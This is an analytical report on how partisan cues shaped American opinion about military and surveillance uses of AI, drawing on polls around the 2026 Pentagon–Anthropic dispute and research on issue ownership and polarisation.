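support = baseline + 0.45 × benefits + 0.17 × hawkishness + 0.10 × risks − 0.01 × principled opposition

Each attitude is measured on a scale from 1 to 7. "Benefits" and "risks" are a person's views of how much AI in general will help and harm society, and "principled opposition" is their average rating of three statements like the one about life-and-death decisions. Suppose two Americans, Maria and Tom, differ only in their view of AI's benefits, which Maria scores 6 and Tom scores 3. Under the formula, Maria's support is 3 × 0.45 = 1.35 points higher than Tom's. That is larger than the 0.91-point gap in American opinion between analysing satellite images and autonomous killing.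 If they instead differed by 3 points only in hawkishness, the gap in their support would be 0.51, and for principled opposition it would be 0.03.

The near-zero figure for principled opposition doesn't contradict Carpenter, because it averages six uses, most of which keep a human in charge. When the researchers looked only at autonomous killing, people with stronger principled objections were clearly less supportive, though a person's view of AI's benefits was still about four times as strong a predictor. People who object to autonomous weapons generally don't extend that objection to software that helps a human choose targets. A company can therefore appeal to a widespread moral objection when it refuses to let its models fire weapons, but mostly not when it refuses to help with target lists.

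People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that some people may think their own country must have a technology if it is dangerous, while others may see AI as important in both good and bad ways. In either case, a politician who warns that AI is dangerous would not necessarily turn voters against military AI.

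In the United States, support was also slightly higher among people who trusted the country to behave responsibly in the world. Two more points of trust went with only about 0.12 more points of support. A person's trust might well change with the president, so this is the closest the study comes to measuring a partisan influence.

These associations were measured at a single point in time and could change once parties take positions. They suggest that military AI might become partisan without any leader mentioning weapons. If Democrats and Republicans came to disagree about whether AI is good for society, their views on its military uses would probably diverge too.

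### Surveillance

Researchers have studied opinion on AI surveillance much less closely, and the most relevant survey from before the dispute covers AI in general. The Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (2026) reports that 60% of Americans distrusted AI somewhat or fully in a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a research group on technology and national security. It also reports that 80% of adults want the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if those rules slow development.

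The Atlantic Council takes this as evidence that the public disagreed with the Trump administration, which wanted contracts to allow "all lawful uses" of AI. But someone who wants rules could also accept every use that complies with them. The question was also about government rules, and a person who thinks the government should set the limits may not want a company to set its own. The Pentagon and Anthropic later argued about whether a company should be able to do that.

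Distrust of AI also differs from distrust of the people using it. Jungherr's respondents in the United States gave their highest rating to the analysis of satellite images, which is surveillance of a foreign enemy. They might well have answered differently about the same technology used on Americans, since their objection would then be to who is being watched.

Even a survey question about intelligence agencies can leave open whose data they would analyse. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence (2021)*, a survey of machine-learning researchers, at least asked separately about autonomous weapons, surveillance and military logistics. But its only explanation of surveillance was that agencies could use AI to expand their capacity to analyse images, video, sound and text. One respondent might picture a terrorist's phone and another her own. When a president later describes a programme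 as aimed at terrorists, and his opponents say that it covers everybody, each side is adding a detail that such a question leaves out.

Horowitz and Maxey's distinction between objecting to a thing and objecting to its results can also be applied to surveillance. Someone who thinks mass surveillance is wrong in itself has a reason to object no matter who is in office, but the reversals in opinion on phone records between 2006 and 2013 suggest that many people's objections depend on who is. That would have made Democrats the more worried party at the start of 2026, under Trump, before leaders had said anything about Anthropic.

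## Which party do voters trust on AI, defence and privacy?

Issue ownership is a lasting public belief that one party handles a given issue better than the other. A voter who has never thought about AI weapons may still have a firm view of which party is better at defending the country, and that view can affect how much weight a leader's signal carries on the new subject. A Republican president starts with an advantage if voters think of military AI as a defence question, but may not if they think of it as a question of privacy or corporate power.

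### How a party comes to own an issue

The political scientist John Petrocik set out the theory of issue ownership in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections* (1996). Each party depends on groups of supporters who care especially about certain problems. Its politicians keep returning to those problems, and voters come to see the party as better at handling them. Candidates then try to make elections about the issues their own party owns. A Republican who gets people talking about crime can gain votes without changing anyone's mind about crime policy. A party can also gain a temporary advantage on an issue, which Petrocik called a lease, when a president from the other party presides over a recession or a failing war.

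Pollsters measure issue ownership by asking which party would do a better job on an issue. NBC News (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters about eight issues between 27 February and 3 March, and let them answer "both about the same" or "neither". A single poll can't separate ownership from a party's current popularity, so the evidence comes from repeated polls. NBC's pollsters had asked about healthcare 48 times since 1991, and Democrats led every time, by 6 to 48 points. Republicans led on crime in 18 of 19 polls since 1993. Neither party owns the economy as an issue. Democrats led on it by 18 points in January 2008, Republicans led by 21 in September 2023, and the parties were tied in March 2026.

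Patrick Egan's *Partisan Priorities* (2013) examined why parties keep voters' trust on the issues they own. It found that parties in power pass more laws and spend more money on those issues, but don't hold more popular positions or get better results on them. It also found that parties tend to be ideologically rigid on these issues and to ignore what citizens want. By that reasoning, a Republican president might pay less attention to public opinion on an AI weapon than on an issue where his party has no reputation to rely on.

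Voters can trust a party on an issue, and stay with it, even when they disagree with its policy. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, found that 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% thought Kamala Harris would have done a better job of it than Donald Trump. So at least 45% of Republicans wanted more regulation but did not think Harris would have handled it better.

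### Defence has an owner and privacy does not

Since 2002, Gallup has asked which party would better protect the country from terrorism and military threats. Republicans have led nearly every year, by an average of 10 points and a peak of 23 in 2014, according to the Star-Telegram. Blake notes in *Trump has squandered Republicans’ typical advantages in 2 key areas* that the exception was 2007, during the Iraq war. The Republican lead later returned, so the Democrats' 2007 lead looks like what Petrocik calls a lease, a temporary advantage on an issue.

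Democrats may have gained another temporary lead on national security in 2026. The Republican lead in Gallup's poll had already shrunk from 22 points in 2023 to 7 in autumn 2025. Then Trump went to war with Iran. Fox News polls gave Republicans a 12-point lead on national security in January 2026 and a 2-point lead by the summer, according to Blake. In an August Reuters/Ipsos poll, 37% of adults preferred the Democrats' approach to war, foreign conflicts and terrorism, and 36% preferred the Republicans'. By September, Rasmussen Reports' *Democrats Now Lead on National Security Issue* put the Democrats ahead.

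Part of this shift reflects the Republicans' general unpopularity. In the same summer Fox News poll, Democrats led by 9 points on the economy, and the Republicans' margin was still 11 points better on national security. If Petrocik was right about issue ownership, the old lead should return once voters stop blaming the party for the war. Until then, a Republican leader who defends an AI weapon can rely less on voters' existing trust in the party than one could have in 2023.

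On privacy, neither party has a record of this kind. The closest issue with a trend is "protecting our constitutional rights", which NBC News had asked about four times. Republicans led by 9 points in 2022 and by 8 in 2023, when Joe Biden was president. Democrats led by 8 in 2025 and by 7 in March 2026, under Trump. This evidence is limited, because there are only four polls and constitutional rights also include free speech and gun ownership. Still, the pattern matches the polls on phone surveillance under Bush and Obama. Voters seem to trust whichever party is out of power to protect them from the government.

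Neither party is clearly more trusted to control corporations, either. Republican politicians have usually been friendlier to business, but their voters do not share that attitude towards AI companies. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) found that about 80% of Americans wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children, with strong support among both Trump and Harris voters. Toscano and Stone wrote the report for the Institute for Family Studies, a research group that has campaigned against federal limits on state AI laws.

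When a company refuses to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance, the dispute can therefore be about any of these issues. The administration can say the company is failing the troops, which makes the dispute about defence, where voters have traditionally trusted Republicans more. The company can say it is protecting Americans from being watched, which should appeal most to voters of whichever party is out of power. Either side can also argue over whether a corporation or an elected government should control the technology, and on that question voters of both parties have reason to distrust the company.

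### Where AI stands

Four polls in 2026, by NBC News, Fox News, the New York Times with Siena, and Pew Research Center, asked Americans to choose between the parties on AI. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports the Fox News poll, and *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports the Times/Siena poll. Pew asked 3,554 adults which party they agreed with, a question about policy rather than competence (*Republican Party advantage on immigration narrows*).

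| Poll (2026) | Question | Democrats | Republicans | Chose neither party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, 27 February–3 March | Would do a better job on AI | 19% | 20% | 61% |
| Fox News, 17–20 April | Would better handle AI | 51% | 46% | 3% |
| Pew Research Center, 6–12 July | Agree with on AI policy | 22% | 23% | 55% |
| New York Times/Siena, September | Trust more to handle AI | 40% | 42% | 18% |

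The last column includes people who were unsure or did not answer. All four leads are small enough to be due to chance. The polls differ mainly in how many people picked a side. When NBC and Pew offered "neither" as an answer, most people did not choose a party. Nearly all respondents to the Fox News poll chose one, but many were probably naming the party they usually prefer. Polls from the same month can also disagree. A week after the Times/Siena poll, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave the Democrats a "significant advantage" on AI.

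The Republicans' 2-point edge in the Times/Siena poll is more interesting beside their standing on other issues. AI was the only issue on which they led. Democrats were ahead by 7 points on the economy, 8 on the cost of living, 7 on immigration and 10 on the deficit. A party's relative lead takes out its general popularity:

relative lead = lead on the issue − average lead on the other issues

For Republicans this is 2 − (−8) = 10 points. Democrats were doing well in general. In a Gallup poll a few weeks later, voters trusted them over Republicans by 44% to 33% on the problem they considered most important, according to Political Wire's *Voters Trust Democrats More Than Republicans* (2026). But that advantage did not extend to AI. Rothschild suggests this was likely because Democratic politicians talked about the urgency of AI but had no common position, while Trump clearly wanted to build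 it as fast as possible. The margin also varied widely by age, with Republicans leading by 15 points among people aged 45 to 64 and trailing by 32 among those aged 18 to 29.

Trump's clear position on AI does not seem to have persuaded his own voters. *Trump and AI*, an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, found that 19% approved of his handling of AI policy and 52% disapproved. The published results do not include the pollster's name, which is a reason for some caution. The table compares the parties' views of his AI policy with their views of his presidency in the same poll.

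| | Approve | Disapprove | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans on Trump as president | 77% | 23% | 0% |
| Republicans on Trump's AI policy | 40% | 18% | 42% |
| Democrats on Trump as president | 4% | 95% | 2% |
| Democrats on Trump's AI policy | 4% | 86% | 10% |

Democrats extended their disapproval of Trump to his AI policy almost automatically. Republicans were less likely to extend their approval, and 42% had no view of the policy. While 73% of Republicans cared more about safety than innovation in AI, only 28% thought Trump put safety first, and 42% thought he put innovation first. Under Zaller's model, undecided supporters should be the easiest for a leader to move, but other Republican leaders could also win them over.

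The partisan gap on AI was almost three times as large when the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people to compare two leaders as when it asked only about regulation. The comparison question asked whether Harris would have done better or worse than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said better. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy, and AI had the largest share of people answering "about the same" (24%). When Annenberg asked only whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said yes, a gap of 24 points. The questions differ in other ways as well, but the comparison shows that Democrats and Republicans can agree more about regulation than their answers about leaders suggest.

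Attitudes to AI itself have also begun to differ by party. Balara reports that in the Fox News poll, 53% of Republicans had a favourable opinion of AI, whereas 61% of Democrats and 64% of independents had an unfavourable one. According to Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* (2026), 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. Axios suggests that Trump's enthusiasm may have reassured Republicans, and that young people, who lean Democratic, may fear for entry-level jobs. Jungherr and colleagues' findings suggest that this division could spread to opinions about AI weapons.

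### How a new issue becomes partisan

Between 2019 and 2022, American states passed several AI laws with votes from both parties. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff investigate why that cooperation happened and why it faded. They studied four laws in detail and surveyed 129 state legislators. They identify four "partisan triggers", features of a debate that can bring existing party loyalties into a new subject.

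| Trigger | Both parties cooperated when | The parties split when |
|---|---|---|
| How people define the problem | The aim was privacy or transparency | The aim was to correct racial bias |
| Which policy tool they propose | Companies had to notify people and get consent | Companies had to test their systems or report data |
| Who takes part | Academics gave most of the evidence | Insurers faced civil-rights and consumer groups |
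| Which policy area the issue joins | The law was about AI in public services | The law joined an old fight over regulating business |

Idaho's 2019 law on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial is an example of this process. The bill's supporters first warned that the software could be racially biased, and a Republican opponent disputed that such bias existed. The bill's Republican sponsor then dropped the requirement that the software be free of bias but kept the rule that the public could inspect how it worked. The legislature passed the bill unanimously. The bail insurance industry, which loses business when judges release people without bail, had helped write the bill, so some of the Republican support came from an established industry protecting itself from a new technology.

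In Illinois, both parties backed a 2019 law that made employers tell job applicants when AI would review their video interviews. Two years later, a small group of Republicans opposed a proposal to make some employers report applicants' race. Colorado's legislature split along party lines in 2021 over AI in insurance pricing, but in 2022 some of the same Republicans voted for a tougher law restricting facial recognition. Six academics had testified for that law, and it covered schools as well as the police, which kept it from becoming another argument about crime. Jacobson and colleagues call this tactic "subsystem shopping", meaning people steer a new issue towards the policy area where they expect the least resistance.

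In the legislators' survey, the parties were most divided on defence and policing. 65% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought the risks of autonomous weapons outweighed the benefits. For police use of AI, the figures were 51% and 18%. The parties hardly differed on self-driving cars (28% and 31%) or personalised recommendations on social media (53% and 48%), and 70% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported privacy legislation. Only about 2% of the 7,355 invited legislators took part, so each party's figure is uncertain by 10 points or more. The 36-point difference on autonomous weapons is too large for chance alone to explain, but the few who replied may not be typical.

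Most of the replies came in around the start of 2022, four years before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Politicians had thus already divided over autonomous weapons, while voters had hardly begun to, if Carpenter's 2013 poll is a guide. Democratic legislators saw more risk in the use of AI for policing, but Jacobson and colleagues cite evidence that Democrats among the public were more willing to support uses such as predictive policing. If voters take their views from politicians, opinion could polarise once they learn where their own side stands.

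The four triggers also suggest how a dispute over company limits might go. A rule against mass surveillance raises privacy and transparency, issues that brought the parties together in the states, while a rule against autonomous weapons raises defence, where legislators already disagreed. Both rules are firm prohibitions, and Republican legislators preferred lighter oversight. These parallels are loose because all four laws concerned civilian uses and the study covered only bills that passed.

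A message can divide voters through its content or through the person who delivers it, and case studies cannot separate the two. *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) reports an experiment that can. In a representative survey of Americans, it randomly varied both the content and the source of messages about AI, then measured support for regulation. The messages covered racial bias, jobs and the social effects of language models. If a message about racial bias divides voters whoever delivers it, the division comes from how the message defines the problem, but if it divides them only when a partisan delivers it, the division comes from the partisan cue. The experiment did not include messages about weapons or surveillance, though the same design would suit them.

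Voters already hold beliefs about AI that politicians could use, according to *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, 2026). Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, describes how the researchers asked about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada what AI would do to prices, products and jobs. Using latent class analysis, which groups people by patterns in their answers, they found four types of belief. Optimists, who expected AI to help workers and lower prices, favoured retraining and education. People who felt threatened expected companies to replace workers and harm consumers, and they favoured rules to delay or prevent job losses.

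These beliefs lined up with party preferences, and the researchers conclude that ambitious politicians could easily exploit them. But a one-time survey cannot show whether voters copied their party's leaders or formed their views from existing attitudes to business and government. If voters formed the views on their own, a leader who changed position would find it harder to persuade them to follow.

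### Republican leaders disagree with each other

Trump has pushed for preemption, a federal law that would stop states from regulating AI themselves. Republican leaders in Congress twice failed to attach it to must-pass bills, as Toscano and Stone recount. Trump then signed an executive order telling his advisers to draft a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Several prominent Republicans resisted, according to Politico's *Poll*, a May 2026 article on a survey of Trump and Harris voters. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee sank a ten-year ban on state AI laws that Senator Ted Cruz of Texas had proposed. Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, opposed preemption and tried without success to pass an AI "bill of rights". In Utah, the White House opposed an AI safety bill by a Republican, who complained about "an unelected federal bureaucrat".

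Republican voters who want to follow their party on AI therefore have to choose which Republican to follow. The disagreement is within one party, so the usual distinction between one-sided and two-sided signals does not fit. Trump's name should still have the most influence, as it did in the POLITICO and Public First experiment. But Trump voters who already dislike a policy can now cite a Republican governor or senator who agrees with them, and dissent from a fellow Republican is harder to dismiss than dissent from a Democrat.

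Politico found that only 13% of Trump's voters wanted the government to stay out of regulating AI, while about three-quarters wanted either strict rules or broad principles. They split 42% to 42% on whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks. 59% wanted the federal government to set the rules, and only 24% wanted the states to. That is closer to Trump's position than to DeSantis's, although a voter can prefer national rules without wanting to ban state ones.

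Toscano and Stone tested whether AI policy could lose Republicans votes. They surveyed nearly 6,200 people, mostly in five Republican-leaning states and Michigan. Each respondent read about a Republican or Democratic congressional candidate who supported making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI regulation, or speeding up permits for data-centre power plants. The researchers took the share who said this made them more likely to vote for the candidate and subtracted the share who said less likely. On balance, both Trump and Harris voters were more likely to vote for candidates who backed liability. Trump voters nationally were close to neutral on candidates who backed limiting state regulation, but those in the states with larger samples were more negative, especially in Michigan and Louisiana.

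The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* presents this as proof that fast AI development is a losing cause for Republicans. The experiment supports a weaker claim, because people are poor judges of what would change their vote, as the researchers warn, and the candidate descriptions did not mention that Trump favoured preemption. Republicans readily followed Trump in other experiments, so some of these objectors might change their minds once they learned his position. Those who already knew it would be harder to persuade.

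The same researchers also showed people statements by public figures with the names removed. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had said that AI works against the working man, and 44% agreed. A smaller share, 35%, agreed with David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, that the country should clear away red tape so its companies can win. The populist Republican argument therefore had more support than the White House's when voters didn't know who had made it.

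These disagreements are mostly about jobs, children and the powers of the states, so a Republican can side with DeSantis on all of them and still support Trump on military uses of AI. The Politico survey question closest to defence asked voters to choose between safe, well-regulated AI and developing it as fast as possible to beat China. Trump voters who identified as MAGA split evenly, 42% to 42%. Among his other voters, 54% chose safety even if China developed AI faster. An administration that accuses an AI company of helping China by restricting the Pentagon would be appealing to voters many of whom did not think beating China was worth fewer safeguards.

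## What happened to opinion when the Trump administration turned on Anthropic?

In late 2024, Anthropic became the first major AI developer with a deal to work on the military's classified networks, and in July 2025 it signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic*. The company refused to let its model, Claude, be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted permission to use it for "all lawful purposes". They argued in private for months. The dispute became public in the last week of February 2026, and voters could then learn which side politicians took.

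### A week of cues

On Tuesday 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Pentagon gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on Friday to drop its limits. Officials said that if it refused, the government might force it to hand over the technology and might also bar it from future defence work.

The Pentagon's case was about who should decide how the military uses AI. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, but that a supplier's restrictions could jeopardise operations and put troops at risk. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the government, not individual firms, should have the final say on how it uses a technology. On this view, Congress and the courts settle what the armed forces may lawfully do, and voters can remove a president who abuses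 his powers, but they did not elect the supplier's chief executive.

Officials said Michael asked Amodei whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States, and that Amodei replied that they could call him and work it out. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said it had already agreed to missile defence. The story still illustrates the Pentagon's worry that a commander with minutes to act might have to ask a company's permission.

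Amodei refused on Thursday, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience accede" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*). He defended the two limits by arguing that current AI is too unreliable to run weapons without endangering troops and civilians, and that surveillance law does not account for what AI can do. The surveillance argument answers the Pentagon directly, because if the law is out of date, a promise to obey it protects people less than it seems to. Michael then accused Amodei of having a "God-complex" and wanting to control the military himself.

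On Friday 27 February, Trump called the company "Leftwing nut jobs", ordered most federal agencies to stop using its products immediately, and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This designation means that a supplier endangers military systems, and it bars the supplier from defence work. It usually goes to foreign adversaries, according to O'Brien and Toropin's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). As Hegseth posted the announcement, Michael was on the phone asking Anthropic to allow analysis of some bulk data on Americans, a person familiar with the talks told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Pentagon made the designation formal in early March, and Anthropic challenged it in court.

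A president's endorsement of a policy usually shows his supporters where he stands, but Trump's post also cast the company itself as a political opponent. Republicans who had never heard of Anthropic now heard from Trump that it was left-wing, regardless of what its rules were. The charge had some history, though few voters could have known it. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" in October 2025. The company had hired several officials from the Biden administration and opposed Trump on state AI laws and chip exports, but it had also put a former Trump White House official on its board.

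Democratic leaders sent a quieter signal. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, criticised the penalties and the "inflammatory rhetoric" and questioned whether politics had driven the decision. Democrats could share his complaint about how the government treated Anthropic without agreeing that suppliers should restrict the armed forces. Many Democratic voters were probably responding mainly to an out-party cue from Trump.

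Other public figures did not divide along party lines. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, backed the administration, while Sam Altman, who runs its rival OpenAI, defended Anthropic. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, called Anthropic's limits "reasonable" because chatbots were not ready for such work. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, thought the government should simply cancel the contract. *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group of former defence and intelligence officials asked Congress to investigate the designation. Guisinger and Saunders's experiments suggest that people like these can persuade voters of both parties before an issue has divided them, but here they had only a few days before the president spoke.

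### Opinion two days before Trump's post

*Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, is the closest thing to a baseline. It reports a Morning Consult online poll of 1,976 adults on 25 February, after Hegseth's threats became public but before Trump attacked the company.

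Democrats and Republicans agreed about how AI should be used. In both parties, 81% said a human should always make the final decision to use lethal force. About three-quarters of each party thought AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight, and more than 70% of each thought that using AI to monitor Americans without a warrant violated the Constitution.

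Democrats and Republicans agreed less about the role of companies. Some 73% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans said technology companies had a responsibility to set limits on their products, even if the government wanted to use them differently. Morning Consult then asked people to choose between letting AI companies restrict their technology, including by banning its use for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and requiring them to give the military full access for the sake of national security. The first option had the support of 58% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans. Overall, 53% chose to let companies restrict their technology and 29% chose full military access.

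Republican support for company limits was 22 points lower on the second question, though the leader and the day were the same. The second question made respondents weigh those limits against national security, which probably accounts for some of the drop. It also mentioned the military, while the first mentioned only "the government", and Republicans may be happier to see a company defy the government than the armed forces.

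The parties were furthest apart on using emergency laws to make AI companies comply. Among Republicans, 54% were in favour and 29% were opposed, compared with 28% and 57% of Democrats. Even before Trump's post, the gap between the parties in a single poll ranged from 0 to 28 points depending on the question. ITIF noted that bipartisan support for company limits narrowed when the question became more specific.

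Only 12% of people had heard "a lot" about the dispute, and 56% had heard "not much" or "nothing at all". Among Republicans who were aware of it, 44% thought penalising Anthropic was necessary for national security, 39% thought it was government overreach, and 16% were unsure. With its informed members this evenly split, the party had not yet united behind Hegseth. Opinion on the designation was especially unsettled, with 30% of all adults unsure.

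### What the March polls found

Ten days later, most Americans still wanted humans involved in decisions to kill. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns on AI policy, commissioned Morning Consult to survey 2,200 adults from 6 to 8 March. Its president had signed the officials' letter to Congress. In its *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 75% agreed that lethal decisions in war "should involve meaningful human judgment", and about 11% disagreed. The poll also found that 62% thought the government should not be allowed to use AI to continuously track American citizens' communications and movements, while 24% thought it should.

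The published results have no party breakdown, but the totals limit how many Republicans could have disagreed about human judgment. Republicans made up a third of the sample, so even if everyone who disagreed had been a Republican, that would be only 32% of Republicans. At least two-thirds therefore agreed or were unsure, which means Trump's attack on Anthropic had not turned most Republicans against the principle Anthropic claimed to be defending.

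Respondents to the same poll agreed much less about what the government should do if an AI company would not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The most popular answer, at 41%, was to negotiate limits or safeguards. Another 12% would require the company to allow those uses, 16% would ban it from doing business in the United States, and 31% were not sure. The answer options did not include Ball's recommendation, which was to end the contract and leave the company alone.

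Data for Progress, a left-leaning polling firm, surveyed 1,251 likely voters for Demand Progress through a web panel on the same three days. The survey also included Demand Progress's questions on Section 702. Neither of its questions about AI named Anthropic, Hegseth or Trump. The military question first explained that the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, said it needed unrestricted access to keep its advantage over countries like China and Russia, and that some companies objected to weapons that can select and kill targets without human approval. It then asked whether the government should be able to compel AI companies to provide unrestricted access for military operations. The surveillance question used the same format to ask about analysing citizens' personal data.

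| Should the government be able to compel access? | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| For military operations: yes | 27% | 27% | 55% |
| For military operations: no | 67% | 62% | 36% |
| For analysing citizens' data: yes | 23% | 17% | 40% |
| For analysing citizens' data: no | 74% | 76% | 52% |

Data for Progress (2026) found that a week after Trump attacked Anthropic, most Republicans supported forcing a company to help with military operations but opposed forcing it to help with Americans' personal data. This is what one would expect if they saw the first as a matter of defence and the second as one of privacy. Most Republicans therefore opposed compulsion on one of the two subjects on which Anthropic had refused to yield.

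Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin's Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) overstates its poll's result by presenting it as opposition to the government's plans for AI. The questions were about forcing companies to hand over access, and a person who opposes that may still want the armed forces to use AI from willing suppliers. For military operations, 53% of voters opposed compulsion, and only 32% strongly opposed it.

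YouGov's regular poll for *The Economist* asked 1,563 adult citizens from 6 to 9 March whether the military should be free to use AI tools "any way it wants" or the companies behind those tools should have the power to limit military uses. Overall, 44% sided with the companies and 25% with the military, while 32% were not sure. Democrats sided with the companies by 64% to 10%, while Republicans sided with the military by 47% to 24%.

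Answers in the same poll now followed party closely. Democrats favoured the companies' side by 54 points and Republicans favoured the military's by 23, a gap of 77 points. People who expected AI to harm society favoured the companies by 34 points and those who expected it to do good favoured the military by 5, a gap of 39. The party gap was therefore about twice as large as the gap between people with different views of AI. Those views were the attitude that best predicted support for military AI in Jungherr and colleagues' survey, which did not examine party.

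### Anthropic or Hegseth

Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reports an online poll of 1,541 registered voters, conducted from 8 to 12 March. The question named both sides of the dispute. The firm told respondents that Anthropic's rules limit military uses of its technology to prevent misuse, and that Hegseth has said AI companies have a duty to support national defence without conditions. Asked whose side they were on, 47% chose Anthropic, 31% chose Hegseth and the Department of War, and 21% were not sure.

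Democrats sided with Anthropic by 78% to 4% and independents by 60% to 17%, but Republicans sided with Hegseth by 62% to 14%. These figures come from the write-up and contradict its claim that support for Anthropic "holds across party lines, though the degree varies". A company that relied on that claim would badly overestimate its support in the governing party.

The same survey also asked, without naming anyone, what should happen if a company does not want the military to use its software for certain purposes. 42% thought the company should decide, 23% wanted the company and the military to work out a compromise, and 17% thought the military should be able to use any important American technology. In the question that named Anthropic and Hegseth, the company's share was 5 points higher and the military's was 14 points higher. But that question did not offer a compromise option, so people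 who wanted one had to pick a side or say they were unsure. The published summary breaks down answers to the unnamed question by sex but not by party. A party breakdown would have provided the best available evidence of how Hegseth's name affected Republicans' answers.

In their comments, some Republicans gave reasons other than loyalty. Several commenters thought a company that takes defence money gives up its say over how the military uses its product. One Republican compared Anthropic to a fork maker that forbids customers to hold their forks in the right hand. He might well have applied the same idea about contracts to any supplier under any president.

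A marketing agency's survey had a different result. Robbins (2026) reports that 48% of 1,000 Americans questioned in March approved of labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, 24% disapproved and 28% were unsure. Yet 61% of the same respondents wanted private AI companies to have a major or limited say in decisions about military AI, and only 24% wanted the government alone to decide. Robbins does not give the exact question wording or a party breakdown. "Supply-chain risk" sounds like a technical finding by experts, so people who approved may not have realised that the label punished the company for limiting how its AI could be used.

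### How wide was the partisan gap?

The gap between Democrats and Republicans grows steadily down this table.

| Respondents who agreed | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human should always make the final decision on lethal force | ITIF, 25 February | 81% | 81% | 0 |
| Technology companies have a responsibility to set limits on their products | ITIF, 25 February | 73% | 65% | +8 |
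| AI companies should be allowed to bar uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons | ITIF, 25 February | 58% | 43% | +15 |
| AI companies should be able to restrict how the military uses their tools | YouGov, 6–9 March | 64% | 24% | +40 |
| Sided with Anthropic rather than Hegseth | Change Research, 8–12 March | 78% | 14% | +64 |

The partisan gap in the table was 15 points or less before the president spoke, and 40 or 64 points two weeks later. Both parties also moved in the direction cue-taking predicts, Democrats towards the company and Republicans away from it. But these differences may not all reflect changes in opinion, because the rows differ in much more than their dates. One firm collected the first three rows on a single day, and the gap grew across them as the questions changed.

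The fairest test compares answers on the same subject before and after Trump's post. None of the March pollsters repeated ITIF's wording, so the pairs of questions below match only by subject. One pair uses Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a random-dial telephone survey of 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March. Quinnipiac asked about military AI without naming any company or leader. The gap is given as an absolute value.

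| Subject | 25 February: Democrats, Republicans | Gap | March: Democrats, Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For forcing AI companies to comply | 28%, 54% | 26 | 27%, 55% (Data for Progress, military access) | 28 |
| For letting companies restrict military uses | 58%, 43% | 15 | 64%, 24% (YouGov) | 40 |
| Against AI surveillance | 63%, 45% | 18 | 74%, 52% (Data for Progress, compelled access to citizens' data) | 22 |
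| Against AI surveillance | 63%, 45% | 18 | 60%, 23% (Quinnipiac, military surveillance for security) | 37 |
| For AI weapons or targeting | 16%, 35% | 19 | 20%, 56% (Quinnipiac, selecting targets) | 36 |

Neither party's support for forcing companies to comply moved by more than a point. More people were unsure in February, which could hide a shift, but leaving them out does not change the result. Among those who took a side, 67% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans opposed forcing companies in ITIF's poll, compared with 71% and 40% in Data for Progress's, a gap of about 32 points in both polls.

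This is the best-matched pair, and it suggests that Trump's post did little to divide the parties on that question. But Hegseth had issued his ultimatum before the February poll, and news reports had discussed emergency powers, so some Republicans may already have followed him by then. Data for Progress also gave respondents both sides' arguments, which tends to weaken party influence, as Tappin and McKay found with policy information.

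The partisan gap on company limits widened by 25 points, which is too much to be explained by chance. With perhaps 600 people from each party in the ITIF poll and 450 to 500 in YouGov's, sampling error would rarely change the gap by more than about 8 points.

### Did the leaders cause it?

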